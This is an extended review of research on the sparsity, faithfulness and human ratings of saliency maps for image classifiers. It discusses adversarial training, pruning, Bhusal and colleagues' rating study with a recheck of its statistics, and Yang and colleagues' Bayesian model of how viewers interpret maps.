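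Adversarial training doesn't always make maps sparser, though. In the traffic-sign experiments in *Smaller is Better*, it lowered the Gini index by 0.03 to 0.05 on the American signs and raised it by 0.01 to 0.03 on the German signs. *Smaller is Better* notes that these pictures have a lower resolution than ImageNet's, but so do those in MNIST and CIFAR-10. The strength of the attack may matter more. These networks were trained with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and by the one-layer analysis, training shrinks only the features that are weaker than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the maps for the American signs looked sparser, and accuracy fell from 97% to 93%. But a second type of network trained at that strength still had a Gini index 0.01 to 0.03 below its ordinary counterpart, which attack strength doesn't explain.

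### Choosing the kind of sparsity

Gong and colleagues generalise the method so that the designer can choose what kind of map the training favours. They drop the fixed limit on $\delta$ and subtract a penalty $h(\delta)$ from the loss the attacker is trying to raise. To the same first-order approximation, the worst case becomes

$$\max_\delta\left\{\mathcal{L} + \delta^\top\nabla_x\mathcal{L} - h(\delta)\right\} = \mathcal{L} + h^\star(\nabla_x\mathcal{L})$$

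where $h^\star$ is the Fenchel conjugate of $h$, a standard construction that turns a penalty on the alteration into a matching penalty on the gradient. One choice gives the elastic net, $\varepsilon_1\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\|_1 + \varepsilon_2\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\|_2^2$, whose squared term should make the pattern of marks more stable. Another, the group norm, treats patches of neighbouring pixels as units, so that whole patches fade or survive together.

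In the picture described above, the map from the network trained with the elastic net had a Gini index of 69.99%, nearly as sparse as the trimmed map, and a relative fidelity of 100%. The 100% is true by construction, because the new map is the plain gradient of the new network, and the measure divides the map's AOPC by that of the same network's plain gradient. Gong and colleagues use a relative measure because the absolute value depends on how confident a network is, so comparing it between networks can be unfair. Still, we can't tell from the 100% whether the new map reflects the new network any better than the old map reflected the old one.

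A measure called DiffROAR gives some independent evidence. It removes the pixels that the maps rank highest from a whole data set, trains a fresh network on what remains, and does the same with the pixels ranked lowest. If the maps had found the informative pixels, removing the top ones should hurt accuracy more. The score is the difference in accuracy between the two, averaged over removals of 10% to 90% of the pixels. Gong and colleagues measured it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a network called EfficientNet:

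| Training (penalty strength) | Gini index | DiffROAR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.53% | 1.81% | 89.04% |
| L1 (0.01) | 56.73% | 2.95% | 90.46% |
| L1 (0.05) | 62.04% | 2.12% | 84.13% |
| L1 (0.10) | 65.53% | 1.97% | 78.85% |
| Elastic net (0.01, 0.05) | 57.35% | 3.24% | 87.67% |
| Elastic net (0.05, 0.05) | 61.84% | 2.11% | 84.69% |
| Group norm (0.10) | 50.07% | 2.57% | 86.83% |
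| Group norm (1.00) | 52.70% | 0.40% | 83.80% |

Gong and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as zero or minor, which is fair for the weakest L1 penalty but hardly for the strongest, which lowered accuracy by ten points. The mild penalties gave the best DiffROAR scores. Every setting with a Gini index above 60% scored worse than the mild elastic net, though still a little better than ordinary training. At least on this data set, some extra sparsity came with better maps, but adding more didn't help.

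They also tested maps on artificial pictures in which they knew where the information was. Each picture had a background with no information about the class, a region showing where the object was, and smaller features that distinguished the ten classes. When they counted only the distinguishing features as correct, elastic-net training raised recall (the share of those pixels that the map marked) from 44.47% to 65.65% and precision (the share of marked pixels that were correct) from 16.22% to 31.29%. But when they scored the object's location as a separate region, recall fell from 9.86% to 8.35% and precision from 32.58% to 26.83%, because the sparser maps had dimmed the location along with the background.

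Whether that is a loss depends on what the viewer wants to know. The answer key also doesn't record which features each network used. A network could label images correctly using only some of the distinguishing features, and a faithful map of it would score lower for leaving out the rest.

Sparsity can also make maps seem more similar than they are. Gong and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starts, on training sets that differed by about a tenth, and compared their maps. Adversarial training made the maps of a pair much more alike. Sparsified SmoothGrad also scored well on a standard measure of image similarity, but only because most of each map was blank. When they compared the marked regions directly, they found that the regions differed.

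One can also skip the attacker and add the desired property to the training loss, as Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, do. Their training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta; X, y) + \lambda\,\Omega(\Phi(\theta, X))$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\Phi$ for its attributions on the training data $X$, and $\Omega$ for a penalty of the designer's choice. The sparsity version rewards a high Gini index directly. Erion and colleagues used it to predict deaths among patients, and with little training data the model was both sparser and more accurate than one without it. The penalty averages each feature's importance over all patients first, so it favours the same few features for everybody. That makes sense for medical records and much less for photographs, where the object can be anywhere.

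For pictures, Gong and colleagues instead penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, which gives smoother maps. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.85, but the network was more than twice as accurate as the original on very noisy pictures. They allowed up to a 10% loss of accuracy when choosing the strength of the penalty. A 1% limit still gave a modest gain in robustness, so the accuracy lost in this kind of training depends partly on the limit chosen. They also tried penalising the gradient directly, but judged by eye that the maps stayed unstructured.

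### Pruning

Pruning is the least direct of these methods because it removes connections without using the map. Researchers hope that a network with fewer connections will rely on fewer features. The L1 results above give reason to doubt this, since researchers also pushed weights towards zero there and the maps hardly changed.

Suwal and colleagues tested pruning in 2025 on Imagenette with ResNet-18, a common convolutional network. They trained the network, removed the smallest weights across all layers, reset the remaining weights to their original random values, and retrained. They repeated this cycle, removing up to 70% of the weights. The network's accuracy changed little, from 84.15% without pruning to between 83.08% and 85.58% at the levels they tested.

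Vanilla gradient maps were sparsest, as measured by the Gini index, at about 10% pruning, and Integrated Gradients maps at about 20%. Many maps looked better focused on the object when 10% to 30% of the weights were pruned, but specks returned to the background from 50% upwards. The vanilla gradient maps of a springer spaniel, however, stayed noisy at every level.

They measured faithfulness by replacing the highest-ranked pixels with values estimated from their neighbours and tracking the network's accuracy. For the vanilla gradient, faithfulness also peaked early, at about 20% pruning. For Integrated Gradients, it hardly changed up to 20%, improved from 30%, and was highest between 50% and 70%, where the maps looked messier.

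One explanation for the messy maps is that they accurately showed what the networks were using. Suwal and colleagues extracted the visual patterns that the networks had learned for the class "parachute". With light pruning, these were mostly canopies against the sky. From 30% pruning onwards, they increasingly included unrelated textures and water scenes, and the network relied more visibly on the background. If heavy pruning makes a network use more of the background, its map should have more marks there. However, this evidence covers only one class, and they judged the patterns by eye.

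On traffic signs, removing 10% to 20% of the weights from a trained network changed the Gini index by no more than 0.01. Pruning before training mostly made the American-sign maps less sparse, lowering the index by as much as 0.25. *Smaller is Better* still describes the pruned networks' maps as sparser and more comprehensible, based on example pictures, and concludes that pruning improves which features the maps mark without making the scores more concentrated. That could be right, because the index ignores where the marks are, but the chosen examples could also have been unusually good.

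*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with the faithfulness results too. Zhang pruned vision transformers, networks that cut a picture into patches and learn which patches to combine. After pruning, the class probability fell faster when Zhang deleted pixels in the order of importance given by the map, which the usual test counts as a sign of a better map. But it also fell faster when Zhang deleted pixels in random order, because pruning had made the networks more sensitive to any deletion.

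A fairer measure is how much better the map's ranking of pixels performs than a random ranking. For the main network, DeiT-III, this advantage was 0.18 before pruning, 0.14 after Zhang removed 70% of the weights and 0.01 after 90%. For a related network, it fell from 0.14 to 0.10 and then to −0.01. At 90% pruning, the maps ranked pixels about as well as chance.

Zhang's other control was a network that received the same extra training as the pruned ones but kept all its weights. Networks usually need this training after pruning to recover their accuracy. On most of Zhang's measures of neurons, learned features and maps, the extra training alone had at least as large an effect as pruning 70% of the weights. Researchers who compare a pruned and retrained network only with the original could easily attribute to pruning a change that the retraining caused.

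None of this refutes Suwal and colleagues. They found their clearest gains in map quality at 10% to 30% pruning, a range Zhang didn't focus on, and they used a different kind of network and different maps. But they compared the deletion curves of different networks directly, so some of the apparent gain in faithfulness might come from the pruned networks being more fragile.

### A map of a different classifier

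A map of a retrained or pruned network suits anyone who intends to use that network. But it may not explain why the classifier a hospital already runs mislabelled a scan, because the new network may label the scan correctly or make the same mistake for another reason.

Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee that two networks behave alike. Zhang measured how much each network's predicted probabilities differed from the original's, where 0 means no difference. After extra training on labels, the unpruned network differed by 0.75, and its average confidence had risen from 0.78 to 0.89. A network with 70% of its weights removed differed by 0.72 after the same training, but by only 0.15 when Zhang instead trained it to imitate the original's outputs. Imitation is therefore the better way to recover accuracy if the pruned network is meant to stand in for the original. At 90% pruning, though, even the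 network trained by imitation differed by 1.03, and its accuracy was 62.6%, against 83.7% for the original.

Removing weights can also reduce accuracy more for some classes than for others. When Zhang removed 70% of the weights without retraining, accuracy on pictures of American alligators fell from 92% to 48%, the worst case among the 100 classes tested. A map might be faithful to that network even though the network no longer recognises alligators reliably.

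Adversarial training also makes blank areas harder to interpret. It makes the network insensitive to small changes, which are all that the vanilla gradient measures. The gradient map could therefore be blank across the background even if replacing the whole background would strongly change the network's output. Saturation causes the same problem, but adversarial training encourages it. Integrated Gradients is less affected because it adds up gradients along the whole path from the baseline to the picture.

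Training can also steer the map towards what people expect to see. Gong and colleagues trained a bird classifier with a penalty on gradients that was heavier outside the areas where experts had looked. The overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the network's maps and in the gaze maps rose from 33.42% to 50.62%, while accuracy fell from 67.58% to 64.99%. They hope that this makes the network decide more as a human would, but the greater overlap shows that its gradients moved, not necessarily that it decides differently.

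If participants predict an adversarially trained network's answers from its sparse maps better than they predict an ordinary network's answers from its cluttered maps, the sparser maps may have helped, or that network may be easier to predict even without maps. Researchers can separate the two explanations by having other participants predict each network's answers without any map.

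## Ratings and preferences

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, published in March 2026, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi showed people maps from three networks and asked what they thought of them. Two of the networks gave much sparser maps than the third, and people liked both better. But people also clearly preferred one of those two to the other, even though their maps were almost equally sparse, so something besides sparsity probably affected their choice.

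### A network with a blur built in

Bhusal and colleagues wanted to correct a side effect of adversarial training. They found that it made maps more stable in one respect, because adding faint random noise to a picture changed its map less. In another respect the maps became less stable. The measure they used for this is relative output stability (ROS), which compares the change in the map with the change in the class scores:

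$$\mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\frac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the map, $z(x)$ is the list of class scores, and $x'$ ranges over nearby pictures that get the same label. The small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. A high ROS means the map can change a lot while the scores hardly change, so lower is better. Adversarial training raised ROS on all three data sets tested (Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette).

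Some of that rise may come from the measure itself. The formula divides each pixel's change by the pixel's original score, and a sparse map has many scores near zero. A change from 0.001 to 0.011 is invisible on the map but counts as ten times the original score. The formula also divides by how much the class scores change, and adversarial training makes those scores less sensitive to small changes in the picture. Either effect could raise ROS even if the visible map changed no more than before.

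Bhusal and colleagues trace instability to curvature. In a one-layer network $f(x) = H(\langle w, x\rangle)$, the vanilla gradient is the weight vector $w$ multiplied by the slope of $H$. The map can therefore change between two nearby pictures only as much as that slope does:

$$\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\| \;\le\; \sup_s |H''(s)|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x'-x\|$$

The saliency map is guaranteed to be stable if $H$ curves gently and the weights are small. This bound doesn't cover deep networks or the ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, so it gives a reason to try the proposed remedy but doesn't show that it will work.

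The remedy is a smoothing block inside the network:

$$\mathrm{SmoothBlock}(A) = A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times 1}\left(G_\sigma(A)\right)$$

$A$ is the stack of grids that a layer outputs. $G_\sigma$ blurs each grid separately, replacing every value with a weighted average over a 3 × 3 window. The 1 × 1 convolution mixes the blurred grids at each position using learned weights, and the block adds the result to the original stack. Bhusal and colleagues put one such block after the first group of layers and trained the network adversarially. The saliency map is the vanilla gradient map of this network, with no blurring afterwards.

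On CIFAR-10, placing the block after the second and third groups of layers hardly changed the Gini index but gave slightly worse ROS. The benefit to ROS also depended on the kind of blur. With a plain average instead of the Gaussian filter, ROS on CIFAR-10 was 2.59, slightly worse than the 2.55 without smoothing.

### The raters' verdict

Sixty-five master's and doctoral students with at least a year's experience in computer vision rated vanilla gradient maps of 20 randomly chosen pictures from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each picture had three maps, one from a naturally trained network (N), one from an adversarially trained network (A) and one from an adversarially trained network with the Gaussian smoothing block (G). Each person rated all 60 maps in random order, without knowing which network had produced each one.

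For each map, participants rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The sufficiency statement was "The explanation provides sufficient information to understand the model's decision." The trust statement was "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." At the end, they saw the three maps of a picture side by side, chose the most comprehensible one and briefly explained why.

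The table shows the answers alongside Bhusal and colleagues' measurements of the same three kinds of network. These measurements, except accuracy, are averages over 1,000 test pictures that all three networks classified correctly.

| | N | A | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency, mean (standard deviation) | 2.08 (0.75) | 2.99 (0.93) | 3.33 (1.03) |
| Trust, mean (standard deviation) | 2.02 (0.82) | 3.08 (0.90) | 3.14 (1.01) |
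| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Gini index, Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Gini index, CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| ROS, Fashion-MNIST (lower is better) | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| ROS, CIFAR-10 (lower is better) | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Faithfulness, Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
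| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

Raters often called the N maps "too noisy" or complained of "highlighting irrelevant pixels". They called the A maps "sharper but incomplete" and wrote that these maps "miss structure around the object". They praised the G maps for clarity, and one rater wrote that such a map "better matches the object".

These comments are useful because they show what bothered people, but two of them need careful interpretation. A rater cannot tell from a map which pixels were irrelevant to the network, only which ones seem irrelevant to the label. A map that matches the object better is more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful. The raters seem to have compared the maps with their own idea of what the network ought to use, which is reasonable, since the study gave them nothing else to compare the maps with.

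### How much of the preference is due to sparsity

The step from N to A fits the case for sparsity well, since the Gini index rose by about 0.2 on both data sets and both ratings rose by about a point. The step from A to G doesn't, because the share of people choosing the map as the most comprehensible rose from 27% to 58% while sparsity barely changed. If all the marks on a CIFAR-10 map were equally bright, going from N to A would remove about 195 of the 1,024 pixels, and going from A to G would put about 10 back.

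So sparsity can't explain why people preferred G to A. It may still explain some of the preference for A over N, but adversarial training can also change which parts of the picture the network relies on, and it may gather the marks into recognisable outlines. The Gini index would not detect that second change. To isolate the effect of sparsity, a study would have to vary it while keeping the network and the arrangement of the marks as similar as possible.

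Bhusal and colleagues attribute G's advantage to stability, and ask whether greater stability makes maps more sufficient and trustworthy to people. Their study can't really answer this. Stability is how little a map changes between nearly identical pictures, but the raters saw only one map per network for each picture, so they couldn't notice that a map was unstable. The explanation also doesn't fit the results very well. N had the best ROS on both data sets but the worst ratings, and on CIFAR-10 the ROS of A and G differed by only 0.01.

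Stability under random noise does follow the order of the ratings, with N worst and G best. Perhaps the blur affects both how much the map fluctuates and how coherent a single map looks, and the raters responded to coherence. That would fit their comments about missing structure, but the study can't test this explanation because it didn't measure coherence separately.

### Checking the statistics

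Bhusal and colleagues report extremely strong evidence that the three networks' mean ratings differ by more than chance would produce, but their figures don't agree with the design of the study. Their analysis of variance gave $F = 200.38$ for sufficiency and $F = 193.86$ for trust, with p-values of around $10^{-71}$ and $10^{-69}$.

With $n$ ratings per network, $F$ is $n$ times the variance of the three means, divided by the average variance of the ratings within each network. For sufficiency, these variances are 0.418 and 0.829, so $F \approx 0.504\,n$, and the reported $F$ of 200.38 implies about 400 ratings per network. The trust figures also imply about 400. But 65 people rating 20 pictures should have given 1,300 ratings per network, and $F$ values of about 655 for sufficiency and 620 for trust. For both measures, the reported p-value matches the reported $F$ if there were 280 ratings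 per network. Some ratings may be missing, or the tests may have used only some of them, but no single number of ratings fits all the reported figures.

The ratings also aren't independent, because each person gave 60 of them and a generous rater tends to be generous throughout. Treating each rating as separate evidence makes the result look far more certain than a study of 65 people and 20 pictures can be. Bhusal and colleagues could have averaged each person's ratings for each network first, or used a model that allows for differences between people and between pictures.

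To estimate roughly which results would probably hold up, suppose the average gap between a person's ratings of two networks has a standard deviation of one point across people, about the same as that of single ratings. With 65 people, the standard error of the mean gap is then $1/\sqrt{65} \approx 0.12$.

| Comparison | Gap in mean rating | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| A over N, sufficiency | 0.91 | 7.3 |
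| A over N, trust | 1.06 | 8.5 |
| G over A, sufficiency | 0.34 | 2.7 |
| G over A, trust | 0.06 | 0.5 |

The finding that N was rated low is therefore reliable, at least for these pictures. G's advantage in sufficiency is probably real. The paper's p-value for the difference in trust between A and G is about $3 \times 10^{-11}$, from a paired test, but a gap of 0.06 on a five-point scale would hardly matter even if it were certain.

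### More trust in a less accurate classifier

On ordinary pictures, A and G make mistakes about twice as often as N. On CIFAR-10, for example, N gets 9.1% wrong and G gets 19.2% wrong. Yet raters agreed more strongly that they trusted the classification when they saw G's cleaner maps, which is the wrong direction if trust should follow accuracy.

Someone worried about attacks has good reason to prefer G, which is much more accurate than N on pictures altered to fool it (53.9% against 4.8% on CIFAR-10). But the raters saw maps, not accuracy figures, and it seems unlikely that many of them were thinking about attacks.

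More trust isn't necessarily a good result for an explanation. Suppose a classifier recognises boats by the water around them. A good saliency map marks the water, and a person who understands the map should rate it as a sufficient explanation of the decision but trust the classifier less. A study that counts high trust as success will therefore favour maps that hide such flaws.

The sufficiency question comes closer to measuring understanding, but it relies on people's judgment of their own understanding. Raters didn't have to predict the network's answer for a new picture or say which part of the picture it could do without, so someone who had completely misread the map could still give it a 5. The ratings were also lukewarm. G, the best rated of the three maps, averaged 3.33 for sufficiency and 3.14 for trust, on a scale with a midpoint of 3.

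The result may not carry over to other pictures or people. Fashion-MNIST pictures are 28 × 28 pixels and CIFAR-10 pictures 32 × 32, so a single mark covers a visible piece of the object. On the larger photographs of Imagenette, which the raters didn't see, adversarial training raised the Gini index only from 0.51 to 0.53 and cut accuracy from 96.3% to 70.8%. The training used a much weaker attack there, which may be why the maps changed so little. The raters, as students of computer vision, have probably seen many saliency maps and may have learned to regard clean ones as good.

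### Ratings compared with an answer key

Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, tested how well people's ratings of explanations match a standard set in advance. They asked ten people per picture to draw around the areas that best explained the label, then combined the drawings into a graded mask that is brightest where the most people agreed. In animal pictures, the brightest area was often the face. They then showed Grad-CAM maps of 100 cat and dog pictures to 200 other people, recruited online. Each person rated ten maps from 1 to 10 for how well the AI explained the object.

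The ratings correlated at 0.43 with how closely a map matched the graded mask, and at 0.27 with how closely it matched the plain outline of the animal. The first match accounts for about 18% of the variation in ratings and the second for about 7% (the squares of the correlations). Nobody rated any map below 3, although several matched both masks badly. Most of these maps were for pictures with more than one cat or dog, and marked only one of them.

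Mohseni and colleagues also found signs of two biases. People rated LIME's blocky patches lower than Grad-CAM's smooth blobs for the same pictures and classifier, and the difference in how well the maps matched the mask didn't account for this. People also seemed to mind missing parts of the animal more than extra marks on the background. The evidence for the second bias is weaker. It comes from comparing the slopes of two fitted lines, one for pictures whose maps marked a lot of the background and one for those whose maps left out a lot of the animal. The two groups contained different pictures, and a slope also depends on how widely the errors vary within each group.

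If people do react this way, making a map sparser could easily lower its ratings. A cut-off that removes some background and some of the animal would raise the ratings a little by removing the background, but lower them more by removing parts of the animal. This matches the complaint that the A maps were "sharper but incomplete". The complaint that the N maps were "too noisy" shows that people also mind marks on the background when those marks are specks. They are probably less bothered by a soft blob that spills over the edge of a cat.

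This study compares saliency maps with what other people marked in the images. Mohseni and colleagues say that this doesn't measure whether a map reflects the classifier. They also trimmed the drawings to the exact outline of the object, so any mark on the background counts as an error even if the classifier used the background. The study therefore shows that ratings are only a rough guide even to plausibility, and it doesn't test them against faithfulness.

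### Maps tuned to please

Liu and colleagues do measure faithfulness in their work on human attention. Their method, HAG-XAI, uses the same layer outputs and gradients as Grad-CAM. It adds adjustable blur and adjustable weights for positive and negative values, and tunes these until the map resembles a record of where people looked. For classifiers, they used 144 ImageNet pictures and two networks. The tuned maps correlated above 0.7 with where people had looked while explaining a label, but in most cases they did slightly worse than Grad-CAM on faithfulness tests, which delete or restore the marked pixels.

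The 2023 preprint by Liu and colleagues has no ratings. In the 2024 journal version, they report that for image classifiers the tuned maps raised user trust but reflected the classifier less well.

Another result from the same study helps explain the loss. Records of people's gaze, when used as saliency maps, did worse than Grad-CAM on the faithfulness tests because the classifiers relied on different features from the ones people looked at. Making a map more like human gaze therefore made it less faithful to the classifier.

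The results were reversed for networks that detect vehicles in street scenes. The gaze records were mostly more faithful than the existing methods' maps, and the tuned maps improved in plausibility, faithfulness and trust together. Trust and accuracy can therefore rise together when the network uses the same evidence as people, but viewers usually don't know whether it does and consult a map to find out.

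For one of the two detectors Liu and colleagues tested, adding only the adjustable blur raised the maps' correlation with human gaze from 0.36 to 0.67. Blurring usually spreads a map's score over more pixels, so the change probably made the maps less sparse, yet it made them much more plausible. Some of the increase is built into the comparison, because the gaze records were blurred too, as is normal with eye-tracking data. Still, both this result and the preference for G suggest that people like marks that are grouped together, which is a separate property from having few marks.

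### Other recent studies

Some studies explicitly ask participants to judge plausibility. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), people looked at paintings, marked the regions they thought relevant to a label such as "Virgin Mary", and then ranked seven maps by how well each matched their marks. This is a clear way to measure plausibility, and Bhusal's raters seem to have made the same kind of comparison without being told to.

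In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) introduce a method that scores whole shapes in a picture, such as a long dark streak or a small bright circle, instead of pixels. They report that people found its explanations easy to use and preferred them to those of standard methods. Because scoring connected shapes changes both the number of marks and their arrangement, this preference doesn't show whether people want fewer marks or connected ones.

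In *ShapBPT* (2026), 20 people ranked four kinds of map on four tasks. The new method, which divides a picture into regions that follow its contents, ranked clearly above a version that cuts parallel to the picture's edges ($p = 0.00008$). Its differences from LIME and Grad-CAM were doubtful ($p = 0.09$ and $0.08$). The analysis treats the 80 rankings as independent although each person supplied four, so the p-values are probably too small. The paper describes the study as small and preliminary.

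Bhusal's raters could compare several kinds of map. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) divided 166 people into three groups and showed each group only one kind, made with LIME, Grad-CAM or Guided Backpropagation. The researchers found no difference between the groups in satisfaction or trust, although they had expected people to prefer Guided Backpropagation, which marks mostly fine edges.

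With about 55 people in each group, the study by Kares and colleagues would reliably detect a gap of roughly half a standard deviation, but it could miss a smaller one. The gap between N and A in Bhusal's study was about a full standard deviation, which Kares and colleagues would very likely have noticed. The two studies used different maps, so their results don't contradict each other. But a speckled map may look poor mainly beside a cleaner one, and people who never see the cleaner one may be fairly content. Someone using a real system normally sees one kind of map, so showing each kind to a separate group is closer to ordinary use.

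Kares and colleagues also asked people how many features they thought the classifier relied on. Those who saw Guided Backpropagation maps reported more features than those who saw LIME's patches. Guided Backpropagation leaves many pixels blank, but this apparently didn't give viewers fewer features to consider.

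## How viewers read noisy and incomplete maps

Someone looking at a speckled map may pick out the part that makes sense and ignore the rest. If people do this easily, a method that removes the specks saves them some effort but tells them little new. But people who filter badly may lose real evidence along with the specks, much as a crude cut-off does. Two claims therefore need checking: that viewers filter out noise mentally, and that part of the object gets lost, either because a sparse map omits it or because the viewer ignores it while filtering.

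Noise here means marks on pixels that the classifier didn't rely on. Viewers have to filter it by appearance, perhaps ignoring marks that are faint, isolated or away from the object. If they do, they will miss any faint, isolated marks on background pixels that the classifier did rely on.

### What people report when they read maps

The most direct evidence of how people read maps would come from interviewing them, asking them to think aloud, having them draw what they think a map shows, or tracking their eyes. Researchers seem to have done very little of this, and the results don't show anyone filtering out noise. The only support for the claim that viewers do this comes from free-text comments and inferences from people's choices.

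Bhusal's raters complained that some maps were "too noisy" and others "sharper but incomplete", so they noticed both faults. But their comments don't show whether noise kept them from understanding the maps. A rater who complained about noise may have filtered it out with some annoyance, or may have failed to make sense of the map at all.

The think-aloud study in *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process* (2021) comes closer, although it used speech recordings instead of pictures. Participants listened to a clip and saw which emotion an AI had detected in it, and some also saw a saliency map of the clip. One participant was satisfied because the highlighted parts matched the words they considered important. Another felt that the map "should highlight all words". A third listened to the highlighted words, tried to infer the emotion from the intonation, and decided that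 the highlighting was inaccurate. All three compared the map with their own judgement, and none described ignoring a mark.

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants wrote down which features they thought an image classifier was sensitive to and which it ignored. The researchers sorted the answers into features that a map could highlight, such as fur patterns, and general attributes. When participants saw saliency maps, features that a map could highlight made up 83.9% of their answers on average, a significantly larger share than without maps. The presence of maps accounted for about 30% of the variation in this share. Maps therefore seem to draw people's attention to features with a location in the picture and away from general attributes, which no map could highlight, however dense or sparse it was.

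Eye tracking could show which marks people skip, but the studies that Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023) review in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* recorded where people looked in ordinary scenes and pictures, not in saliency maps. Recordings of people reading saliency maps would also need careful interpretation, because people can grasp the gist of a scene without moving their eyes. They also tend to look at the centre of a picture whatever it contains, and at places where they expect an object that turns out not to be there. A viewer could therefore notice scattered specks without looking directly at any of them, or stare at a mark and then dismiss it.

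### Comparing the map with an expected map

Yang and colleagues' theory of how viewers read maps doesn't need a separate filtering step. In this theory, viewers begin by assuming that the AI would label the picture as they would. They then compare the map with the regions they would mark themselves to justify each possible label. The more the map resembles the regions they would mark for a label, the more they believe that the AI chose that label.

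The theory expresses this with Bayes' rule, which specifies how evidence should change a belief:

$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $e$ is the map and $c$ is a label. The prior $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability, in the viewer's mind before seeing the map, that the AI chose $c$. The likelihood $p(e \mid c, x)$ is the probability that the viewer would have given this map as the explanation for $c$. The denominator sums over the labels under consideration so that the resulting beliefs add up to 1.

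The likelihood depends on how similar the map is to the expected map $e^P$ for that label:

$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\left[-\lambda\left(1 - \mathrm{sim}(e, e^P)\right)\right], \qquad \mathrm{sim}(e, e^P) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\, e_i^P}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (e_i^P)^2}}$$

The similarity between two maps is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they have the same pattern of scores and 0 if they have no marked pixels in common. The exponential comes from a law proposed by the psychologist Roger Shepard, that people's tendency to treat two things alike falls roughly exponentially as the things become less similar. The one adjustable number, $\lambda$, controls how quickly this tendency falls.

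### How well the theory predicted people's answers

Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 photographs, of which a ResNet-50 network had labelled 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. Participants guessed which of two labels the network had given each photograph. One option was always the true label, and the other was the network's answer when it was wrong, or a label it tended to confuse with the true one when it was right. A control group of 41 people saw only the photographs, and their answers supplied the prior. Another 46 people also saw saliency maps.

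Two more groups, of 65 and 72 people, drew the expected maps on blurred copies of the pictures, one group for the true labels and the other for the alternatives. The researchers averaged the drawings for each picture and label. These drawings record what people expect a map to show, but not what they understand from a map they have seen.

About 73% of the time, people in the control group predicted that the AI would choose the true label, so they mostly expected it to label pictures as they would. The maps raised the share of correct predictions from about 33% to 47% on pictures the AI had mislabelled, but lowered it slightly, from about 86% to 83%, on pictures it had labelled correctly. The improvement on mislabelled pictures is substantial, but 47% is still no better than guessing at random between the two labels.

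Across the pictures, the theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how often participants were right. Much of this correlation probably comes from the prior, so it supports the theory less strongly than its size suggests. The control group had already answered questions about the same pictures, so a prediction that ignored the maps would also have done fairly well. Yang and colleagues also hadn't planned this analysis in advance.

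A better test, which they did plan, measures how much the comparison with expected maps adds to the prior. They predicted each picture's answers after fitting $\lambda$ to the other 88. The full theory's mean squared error was 0.014 lower than that of the prior alone (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.024). The maps changed the share of correct predictions by 8 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 17, which implies a mean squared error of about 0.035 for the prior alone. The comparison with expected maps therefore removed around 40% of the error. This is good evidence that viewers make some comparison of this kind, but weaker evidence for the exact formula, because a version that added up pixel-by-pixel differences instead of using cosine similarity did only slightly worse.

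On 33 of the 89 pictures, people who saw the map predicted the AI's answers less accurately than the control group did. Yang and colleagues attribute this to poor maps. Some of the drops may be due to chance, since the groups contained different people and the difference between them on any one picture has a standard error of up to about 10 percentage points. According to the theory, an accurate map can also mislead viewers if it resembles what they expect for the wrong label.

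The drawings have two weaknesses. For the true label, participants were told only to enclose the object, whereas for the alternative they were asked what the "robot" had attended to. An outline of a whole dog may include more than a person would mark to justify the label "dog". The researchers also excluded 95 of the 160 people who drew for the true labels, because their drawings differed too much from the average. They did this to remove inattentive participants, but it may also have removed people with unusual expectations.

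A more important limit for the question of noise is that the experiment doesn't show how people cope with the scattered specks of a gradient map. Yang and colleagues made each map by averaging 1,000 random masks with soft edges, giving more weight to masks that kept the network's confidence in its label high. Some of the maps were more diffuse than others, but this method produces smooth patches.

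### What the theory implies for noise and missing parts

The formula can still illustrate how the two faults compare. Suppose a viewer expects a map of the 100-cell grid to mark all 20 cells of the object. The two faulty maps from earlier, one with a background haze at 0.5 and the other with half of the object missing, have these similarities:

$$\mathrm{sim}_{\text{haze}} = \frac{20}{\sqrt{20 + 80 \times 0.25}\,\sqrt{20}} \approx 0.71, \qquad \mathrm{sim}_{\text{half}} = \frac{10}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{20}} \approx 0.71$$

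Both maps are equally far from what the viewer expects, although their Gini indices are 0.13 and 0.90. This example is only an illustration, because Yang and colleagues did not vary sparsity. They also rescaled every map so that its lowest score was 0, which would remove a perfectly even haze and raise the map's similarity to 1. But if even one background cell starts at 0, rescaling changes nothing and the similarity stays at 0.71.

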